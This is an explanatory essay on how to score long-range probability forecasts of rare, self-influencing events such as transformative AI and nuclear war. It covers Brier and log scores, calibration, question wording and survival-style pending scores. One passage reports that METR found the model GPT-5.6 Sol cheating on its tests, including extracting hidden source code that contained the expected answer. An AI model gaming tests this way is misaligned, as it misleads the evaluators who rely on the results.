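# Scoring long-range forecasts of rare, self-influencing events

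## Why these forecasts are hard to score

Forecasters who state probabilities can usually check their accuracy. A weather service that announces a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts it can tell how reliable its percentages are. This check isn't available for forecasts of events that have seldom or never happened and that lie years or decades ahead. Nobody can rehearse the event, and people who read the forecast may act in ways that cause or prevent it. The main examples today are the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence and its effect on economic growth, and an older example is nuclear war.

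In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Forecasters define the term differently, but it usually means AI whose effect on society or the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky has in mind systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Even if the first figure were exactly 10% and a written rule settled whether the event had happened, the outcome alone would not show whether the forecast was good. Karnofsky would not be wrong if 2036 ended without transformative AI, since he thought that more likely, or if it arrived in 2033, since he gave arrival by 2036 a one in ten chance.

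A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how strongly the forecaster expects an event. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A 50% forecast is a best estimate, though it is commonly misread as a refusal to forecast. The 2025 blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* compares it to the National Weather Service announcing a 50% chance of rain. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex*, a paper on the theory of scoring, makes the stronger claim that no probability forecast can be "wrong", because it only puts an uncertain opinion into precise form. A score can still measure the forecast's quality.

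### The Brier score and the log score

The oldest score in common use comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.) The log score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Lower is better for both scores.

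| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

In the rows for 1% and 10%, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by less than 0.01 if the event does not happen, although one forecaster thought it ten times as likely as the other did. If the event does happen, both get terrible Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, while the 1% forecaster's log score is twice the 10% forecaster's. The log score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

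In 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders that they had collected in 1988 and 1997, and they reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65% of the answers were zero. Because the log score is infinite when an event given zero probability occurs, the researchers changed every 0 to 0.01, which caps the worst possible score at 4.61. A floor of 0.001 would have capped it at 6.91, so the scorer's choice of floor partly determines how bad a miss looks for rare events. Tetlock and colleagues still recommend the log score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then occurs.

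### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Brier worried about forecasters who "play the system", working out which forecast will score well instead of saying what they think. His score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports f. The score that he or she should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the forecast f, and the squared term is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.09 from forecasting 10%, 0.10 from forecasting 0% and 0.13 from forecasting 30%.

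Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when only an honest report gets the best expected score. The Brier and log scores both qualify, but many sensible-looking rules do not. For example, the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome. If a rule uses the absolute difference instead, with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.18 from reporting 10% and 0.10 from reporting 0%. Anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not does best under this rule by reporting 0%, which makes it poorly suited to collecting opinions about rare disasters. A strictly proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, but an honest forecast may still be a poor one.

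### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events occur. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* explains that about 20% of all forecasts of 0.20 should be for outcomes that occurred. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

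Three hypothetical forecasters answer 100 questions, of which 10 turn out "yes". The base rate, meaning how often events of the class occur, is therefore 10%. Ana says 10% every time. Ben and Cleo pick the same 20 questions as the risky ones, and 8 of those turn out "yes", compared with 2 of the other 80.

| | Risky 20 (8 happen) | Other 80 (2 happen) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
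|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | yes, overall | no | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% | 2.5% | yes | yes | 0.068 |
| Cleo | 80% | 20% | no | yes | 0.124 |

Cleo knows as much as Ben about which events are likely but still scores worse than Ana, who knows only the base rate. Ana's percentages are right on average, but they don't help anyone tell which events are more likely than others.

The same split between calibration and discrimination appears in real forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists forecasting nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.002 and 0.003. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination, meaning they were better at telling which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers.

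### Four difficulties

These scoring methods work well for rain forecasts. Forecasts like Karnofsky's face four separate obstacles, each of which removes a condition that ordinary scoring depends on.

These forecasts are hard to score partly because the events are rare. Scoring relies on an average over many outcomes, with enough events and non-events for luck to cancel out, and a handful of forecasts of a rare event doesn't provide enough. If a householder puts the chance of a fire at home this year at 1 in 1,000, and her neighbour puts the chance for his own, similar house at 1 in 50, most likely neither house will burn and both forecasts will get an almost perfect score. An insurer with a million houses to track could soon tell which figure was more accurate.

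The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how much a score can depend on one event. Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists among them said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, on average; the others said 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007. In that case the specialists did worse, 0.85 against 0.73, although their knowledge and reasoning in 1997 were the same either way.

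The base rate of a rare event is also hard to establish because it depends on which cases are counted. Tetlock and colleagues counted 5 changes of nuclear status in 42 country questions over 25 years, or 12%, after restricting the list to countries that might plausibly build a bomb. Including countries such as Iceland and Fiji would have lowered the rate. The problem is worse for events without precedent, for which a base rate can be impossible to construct, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

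A long wait for the outcome can make a forecast hard to score usefully even when the event is common. People retire every day, but a thirty-year-old worker who forecasts whether her pension will be enough to live on won't learn her score until it is too late to save more. The next return of Halley's comet is also decades away, but nobody worries about that forecast. Ordinary scoring assumes that the outcome arrives while the score can still help the forecaster learn or help others decide whom to believe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this problem first among its ten challenges for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity: a rigorous answer to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, and by then it may be too late to act.

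Converting a yearly risk into a total is also more error-prone over a long horizon. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues warn against averaging the yearly figures, which gives 1%, or adding them, which gives 100%.

These forecasts are also hard to score because there is no series of comparable forecasts on which to test the method before relying on it. This problem is separate from rarity. Jet engines seldom fail in flight, but engineers can run them to destruction on a test stand. Karnofsky contrasts his position with that of the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight, who had hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections. He had no set of similar past forecasts to look back on. *Information, incentives, and goals in election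 forecasts*, by Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, discusses how hard it is to evaluate the calibration of even presidential forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

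The remaining obstacle is that the forecast can alter the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a traffic forecast that a road will be jammed, which leads drivers to take another route and so keeps the road clear. Similarly, a warning of war that frightens governments into preventing it would score as badly as a false alarm. This influence violates an assumption that Boeken and colleagues trace to McCarthy (1956), who stated that the forecaster must not influence the event. The derivation above implicitly makes the same assumption by holding p fixed while f varies. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when p changes with f, the report with the best expected score generally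 differs from what the forecaster believes.

All four obstacles apply to forecasts of transformative AI. The event has no precedent, most of the probability lies decades out, no one can rehearse the transition, and a widely read forecast may attract investment or regulation.

### A person, a model and a claim

Someone who asks whether a forecast is good may be judging the forecaster, a model, or the claim itself. People judge a forecaster by a track record, which is the set of that person's past forecasts whose outcomes are known, with their scores. A model is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into forecasts and that others can rerun on past data. Karnofsky's forecast involves all three. He says he has no clearly relevant track record. The analysis he finds most informative is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. His claim is a set of three percentages, which someone could accept or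 reject without a view on either him or Cotra's model.

A good score on one subject does not carry over to others. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat other forecasters on that subject, but when Tetlock and colleagues asked about border changes and secession, specialists in those conflicts did no better than everyone else (0.097 against 0.092, where lower is better). The proliferation specialists scored 0.034 on their own subject, but that does not prove they were better forecasters than the border specialists, because borders were harder to predict. According to Gneiting and Raftery, scores can be compared directly only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. Scores on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones either. Knowing people's past scores can improve accuracy on short-range questions, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario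 Analysis* lists extending this to long-range questions as an open problem.

Models add a difficulty because someone chooses the inputs and may adjust the output. A good published record may therefore reflect that person's judgment rather than the model, and a model that did well on past data may fail under conditions unlike any in that data. A single forecast is also weak evidence of its source's skill. If a careful forecaster and a reckless guesser both give an event a 90% chance and it happens, both earn a Brier score of 0.01.

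One advantage of a single claim is that readers can check it for consistency before any outcome is known. Karnofsky reports such a check on Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers. The median answer was about 2061 among those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about 2138 among those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. Since the second milestone should follow soon after the first, he concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard. This inconsistency is a fair reason to give the survey less weight, but it doesn't show which date is closer to the truth.

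Large macroeconometric models, which are systems of equations estimated from past data to represent a whole economy, are a useful comparison for forecasts like these. Governments and central banks relied on elaborate models of this kind, and there is a long record of their forecasts and the outcomes. They also raise the problem of influence, because policy that responds to a forecast changes the economy that the model describes. The comparison is limited, though, because macroeconomic forecasters can check their predictions within a year or two against monthly or quarterly statistics on quantities such as output, inflation and unemployment. A forecaster of transformative AI has no such series to check against, so even a model's excellent record on inflation would be poor evidence that a similar method can predict when an unprecedented event will happen.

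## Writing a forecast so that it can be scored later

Computing a Brier score requires a stated probability and an agreed outcome, and many long-range forecasts have neither. The forecaster has to state the probability and define what would count as the event when making the forecast, because people tend to disagree about what the wording meant once they know what happened.

One forecast from 1977 was that the average fuel efficiency of cars in the United States would be 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. In a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser counts it among the old forecasts precise enough to judge. Someone writing it today should still go through six steps.

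1. Name the event. "Average fuel efficiency" could mean new cars or every car on the road, with or without pick-up trucks.
2. Name the source that will decide it, such as a particular government table, and say whether the first published figure or a later revision counts.
3. Give the date. "In 2000" is clear, but "by 2000" leaves open whether the year 2000 itself counts.
4. Give a probability, or a distribution if the answer is a number or a date. The 1977 range has no probability attached. A scorable version might put 80% on 27 to 29, 10% on anything lower and 10% on anything higher.
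5. State the conditions. If the forecaster assumes that Congress will keep federal fuel standards, the forecast should be void if Congress repeals them.
6. Say what happens if the source disappears or changes its method. Another series can replace it, a named person can decide, or the question can be void.

The probability comes fourth because it depends on the event, the source and the date. A forecaster might give the range a probability of 80% for new cars and 5% for all cars on the road.

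Step six matters because statistics are often discontinued before a long forecast can be scored. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) lists 17 forecasts of gross national product, a measure that fell out of use in the 1990s, and eight about places that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Without a rule written in advance, a forecaster who is doing badly can treat any change in the statistics as a reason to cancel the forecast.

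When no statistic measures an event, a forecaster can name people who will decide later whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser gives an example from Metaculus, a forecasting website, which asked whether certain companies would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that a new low-energy nuclear reaction worked. Two named judges were to decide, and three named physicists would vote if the judges disagreed. Naming judges makes a vague phrase usable, but the forecaster then has to predict the judges' opinions as well as the physics. The forecaster also has to allow for judges who can't or won't serve, which is a serious risk over thirty years.

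### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He concluded that we can learn little of value from past forecasting exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to advance by 2000 from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This came true in 1997 if a machine that beats people at chess counts, but it did not come true by 2000 if the machine has to be good at most things that clever people do. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet would satisfy this in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere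 would be at 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to judge. The measured figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong.

Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. When the researchers in Mullins's study tried to verify it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. They could verify only 435 of the study's 761 usable forecasts.

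Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" are too vague for this. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

A forecaster can fix these three faults alone, but the other four depend on whoever designs the exercise. Most exercises offer no baseline, so a high hit rate may only mean that the forecasters picked easy questions. Incentives to be accurate were weak, since nobody connected with the best-known studies seems to have gone back to check the forecasts. Few studies were set up to show why some forecasts did better than others. Old forecasts may also differ too much from those a reader has to judge today. Muehlhauser thought that Tetlock's long-running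 study of expert forecasts came closest to avoiding these problems, though few of its long-range results were available when he wrote.

### What the hit rates measure

Several researchers have scored old technology forecasts anyway. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods and time horizons. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins, one of its co-authors, to repeat the exercise for long-range forecasts on a wider set of subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020.

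| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | A panel judged that it arrived by 2000 | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | It happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten years or more ahead | It happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
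| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | It existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how each study defined success. Fye and Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event forecast in 1996 for 2020 had to happen between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that anyone in a developed country had fully tested, put on sale or used experimentally by 2020. A weapon that an army first fielded in 2005 would therefore count as a success only under Kott and Perconti's rule.

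Kott and Perconti's accuracy figure also depends on the measure. It is 76% as an average of the experts' scores, 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success, and 89% if a forecast only had to point to a promising line of research. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, treating a statement that a technology might be possible if research went well as a statement that it would exist. They did not count technologies that arrived but that no one had forecast, a gap they call "far more profound" than the study's other limitations.

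The choice of documents affects the success rate as much as the choice of scoring rule. Fye's team found that 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, yet the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample, all at least ten years ahead, succeeded 37% of the time under nearly the same rule. Muehlhauser had picked Mullins's documents partly for the effort their authors had put in. Mullins also reports that 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of forecasts from experts. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the document.

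Forecasts about computing did better than others in both Albright's and Fye's work, and Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for information technologies against 65% for physical ones. Albright attributes computing's better results to steady trends in cost and capability that already existed in 1967 and that forecasters could extend.

A hit rate means little unless we know how often guesses would have succeeded. For comparison, Mullins built a null model in which the event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year window, and a guesser picks a forecast length at random between 1 and 36 years. A ten-year forecast with a 30% margin covers seven years, so it has a 7 in 59 (12%) chance of success. Averaged over all forecast lengths, the guesser's success rate is 21%.

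Muehlhauser is not convinced by the null models in Fye's and Mullins's studies. Mullins's guesser predicts when something will first happen, but many of the real forecasts were about something else. One from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong, with an error of 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another, from 1978, predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. The 59-year window for guesses is also arbitrary, and doubling it would halve the guesser's success rate.

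Mullins's statistical test could only detect methods that did worse than random guessing, so it doesn't support the conclusion that every method did better. In the sample used for the test, expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and random guesses 21%. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that the experts were better.

### One name, several events

Forecasts of transformative AI have the same wording problem as the forecast of "high-IQ machines". The usual comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't do much to clarify what counts as transformative. By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Someone could argue from those figures that ordinary computers already count.

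Cotra's biological anchors model instead uses a growth threshold, which software meets if it makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. If growth is now 3% a year, that means 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23. But the definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, and no statistical office measures what growth would have been under that assumption. If regulation or habit slowed adoption, software could meet the definition without measured growth ever reaching the threshold.

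Other definitions, such as Karnofsky's and the one in Grace and colleagues' survey, concern the work that machines can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can with the same efficiency as a human. Question platforms such as Metaculus tend to list specific tests that a single system must pass, which makes a question easier to settle, but a system might pass every test without affecting most jobs.

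These differences can move a date by years. Suppose two forecasters agree that software able to do any desk job will arrive in 2034, and that firms will take until 2042 to use it widely enough for growth to jump. If one defines transformative AI by ability and the other by growth, they will answer 2034 and 2042 respectively. Averaging their answers gives 2038, a year in which neither expects the software to arrive or growth to jump.

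In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for automating AI research was about 2104, 43 years after the median date for machines surpassing people at every task. These dates are inconsistent because AI research is one of those tasks. Karnofsky noted another gap, between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The researchers assigned the differently worded questions at random, so the gaps probably reflect the wording rather than differences between the groups of experts.

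### When precise criteria fail

A forecast can specify a number and a source and still lead to a dispute. Suppose someone had asked in early 2026 whether any AI model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

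Both scores are genuine, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it can retain. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Scores also depend on how much reasoning the testers allow. Across the reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness and at least 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness.

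ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. News coverage soon mixed the two up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The question about 90% would have needed to specify the harness and whether any reasoning setting counted. Since ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, "the score on the ARC Prize leaderboard" is no longer specific enough as a source.

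METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had a harder problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). That horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

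| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A forecaster who had given a 70% chance that this model's time horizon would exceed 24 hours would get a Brier score of 0.49 under METR's standard method and 0.09 under either alternative. Specifying the standard method would settle the score, but not whether the horizon actually exceeds 24 hours, since 24 lies well inside the interval of 5 to 40. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The test also has few tasks of the right length, with only five of its 228 meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A question that relies on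 METR therefore needs a rule for the case where METR publishes a number but says it isn't robust. Voiding the question is probably the most honest choice, although it discards a forecast just when models have become too capable for the test to measure well.

### Turning a slogan into four questions

The forecast "AI will transform the economy within a decade" can't be scored because it doesn't specify a measure, a data source or a probability. Its claim that AI will be the cause needs a separate question. The table below shows one way to make the forecast scorable, with the decade starting at the end of 2026. Other thresholds could be used, and the probabilities are invented.

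| Question | Who decides | If that fails | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will world output, after inflation, grow by at least 10% in any year from 2027 to 2036? | World Bank figures as they stand on 31 December 2037 | International Monetary Fund figures | 3% |
| Will US output per hour worked grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2026 to 2036? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, non-farm business series, same date | OECD figures for the whole US economy | 15% |
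| Will fewer than 70% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job, on average over 2036? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, same date | OECD employment rate for the same ages | 5% |
| If any answer above is yes, will a panel judge that AI was the main cause? | Majority of five economists, named in 2026, voting in 2038 | Void if fewer than three can vote | 80% |

Each threshold is meant to exclude ordinary events. World output grew by more than 6% in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic, so a 5% threshold would have been too low. The employment question uses a yearly average because the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job briefly fell just below 70% in April 2020. A rise of 4% a year in output per hour would be about twice the average since the late 1940s.

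The questions also reveal disagreements between people who appear to agree. One person who believes the slogan may expect faster productivity growth with nearly everyone still employed, while another expects mass unemployment. Someone who meant that AI will change how people study or shop would need different questions.

If only the productivity threshold is crossed and the panel credits AI, the four Brier scores are 0.0009, 0.7225, 0.0025 and 0.04, an average of 0.19. If no threshold is crossed, the panel question is void and the other three average 0.009.

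## Scoring a predicted date while the event has not happened

A forecast that spreads probability over future years is a series of smaller forecasts, so it can be partly scored before the event happens. If a forecaster gives 13% to the first year, 11% to the second and the rest to later years, the 13% can be scored when the first year ends, even if the event is decades away. Statisticians call such a forecast right-censored while it is pending, because only its early part can be checked so far.

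The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event not happening by time t. It starts at 1 and falls as t grows. The hazard is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. With yearly hazards h₁, h₂ and so on,

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

While the event is pending, the forecaster's log score after t years is −ln S(t). If the event happens in year t, the score becomes −ln of the probability the forecaster gave that year, which is S(t − 1) × hₜ. All forecasters must use periods of the same length, because dividing a year's probability among twelve months leaves less for each month and so worsens the score when the event happens.

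The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the forecaster's total penalty is −ln(1 − h) for each year without the event plus −ln h for the year it happens, where h is the forecast probability that the event happens that year, given that it hasn't yet. Each term is an ordinary log score, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that an extension of the log score is strictly proper for such data.

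The Brier score is harder to adapt. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes the standard method, which gives extra weight to some patients with known outcomes to stand in for those the researchers lost track of. That works with hundreds of patients, but someone judging one forecast of one event has no other cases to reweight. The Brier score can still grade a fixed claim such as "by 2030" once 2030 is over.

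### How little a quiet wait proves

Forecaster A has a median of 5 years, meaning that A gives the event a 50% chance of happening within 5 years. Forecaster B has a median of 25 years. If both believe that the hazard is the same every year, A's yearly hazard is 12.9% and B's is 2.7%.

| Years without the event | S for A | S for B | Evidence from the wait | Whole record if the event comes the next year |
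|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.1 to 1 for B | 4.2 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.4 to 1 for B | 3.4 to 1 for A |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.7 to 1 for B | 2.7 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.0 to 1 for B | 1.6 to 1 for A |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 16 to 1 for B | 3.4 to 1 for B |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios, the probability one forecaster gave the observed record divided by the probability the other gave it. After three quiet years, the pending scores are 0.42 for A and 0.08 for B, and the ratio is 0.92/0.66, or 1.4, in favor of B. Someone who initially considered A and B equally credible should now put 58% on B, which is far from conclusive.

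If the event then happens in year 4, to which A gave a probability of 8.5% and B gave 2.5%, their scores become 2.46 and 3.68. The whole record, including the three years without the event, favours A by 3.4 to 1. A scores better than B if the event happens at any time in the first 14 years, nearly three times A's median. If the event does not happen, it takes 27 years for the record to favour B by 20 to 1.

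When an early forecast's median date passes without the event, the evidence against the forecast is weak, though this is usually when people declare it refuted. If S(t) is the probability the forecast gave to the event not happening by time t, the wait can favour a rival forecast by at most 1/S(t), because the rival can't have given more than 100% to nothing happening. At the median, that limit is 2 to 1. Metaculus forecasters once had a median of January 2026 for a weak form of human-like AI, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed with the question still open, which gave the forecast a log score penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, the same as for giving 50% to a coin landing heads. For a forecaster who had put 95% on arrival before February 2026, S would be 0.05, and the evidence against the forecast could be as strong as 20 to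 1.

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how slowly this evidence builds up. On average, the specialists gave an 11% chance of a nuclear war within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. If we treat each average as one forecast, 25 years without one favour the specialists' forecast by 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09 to 1.

Some scorekeepers leave a prediction out of their tally until they can call it a hit or a miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does this, and in early September it had settled 5 of 11 predictions, with one hit. A scorekeeper has few other options when a prediction gives only a deadline and no probabilities. However, the method temporarily favours hits, because a prediction for 2030 can count as a hit in 2027 but can't count as a miss until 2030 is over.

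Pending scores also do not measure a forecast's accuracy for the years still to come. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) points out that no scoring rule can distinguish between two forecasts that differ only beyond the observed period. A third forecaster who agreed with A about the first three years and ruled the event out after that would also score 0.42 today. So a respectable score on transformative AI up to 2026 would be no evidence for the same forecaster's figure for 2060.

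### Turning yearly risks into totals

If the hazard is f in every period, the chance of at least one event in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Tetlock and colleagues used this compounding rule to check whether their forecasters' answers for 5, 10 and 25 years were consistent. If a forecaster says 20% for five years, the rule gives 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. Adding up the five-year risks instead gives 40% and 100%. A forecaster who answered 20%, 50% and 80% would differ from the compounded figures for 10 and 25 years by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and from the sums by an average of 15.

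Forecasters' actual answers were closer to compounding (an average gap of 8 points) than to adding (10 points). Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these forecasters stayed anchored to their first number, and found that the proliferation specialists strayed least from compounding. Raising later figures too little can also offset a first figure that was too high. Someone who starts at 50%, far too high, and then says 60% for both later dates may score better than someone who compounds correctly from 50%.

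A forecaster can be right to depart from the rule, because it holds only when the risk is constant and she knows what it is. Suppose she thinks the yearly hazard is either 2% or 18%, with equal probability. Her forecast should be 10% for the first year and 52% for the first ten years, the average of the ten-year risks under the two hazards. Compounding 10% over ten years would give 65%, which is too high. If ten years pass without the event, she should be 86% sure that the hazard is the low one, and her forecast for the eleventh year should drop to about 4%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that risks can change over time, but they doubt that this explains the gaps in answers about 1997 to 2022.

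The rule can also be used in reverse to check a published forecast. The specialists' average chances of nuclear war were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. These imply a yearly hazard of about 0.5% in the first decade, 0.4% from then until 2022, 0.9% from 2022 to 2047 and 0.3% after that. This pattern is mathematically possible, but anyone who accepts it needs a reason to think that the second quarter of this century is twice as dangerous as the first and nearly three times as dangerous as the second half. Averaging the forecasts of people who each assumed a constant hazard could not produce the rise, because the hazard implied by such an average always falls over time. The rise may come partly from rounding to tenths.

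Some combinations of answers are impossible, like the dates for AI research and for all tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The chance that an event happens by 2040 also cannot be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030. Forecasters A and B both avoid such errors, but their medians are 20 years apart, so consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### Measuring how much a forecaster's mind changes

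A forecaster who swings between 20% and 80% every month without becoming any surer is probably reacting to noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that if a forecaster updates by the rules of probability, the expected movement in their forecasts equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0 or 100%.

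The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, which the forecaster doesn't know yet. The expected value of q, written E[q], must equal p, since anyone who expected to be at 40% tomorrow ought to be at 40% already. Then

expected movement: E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty: p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

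The same holds for every later step. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a forecast that starts at probability p has an expected total movement of p(1 − p).

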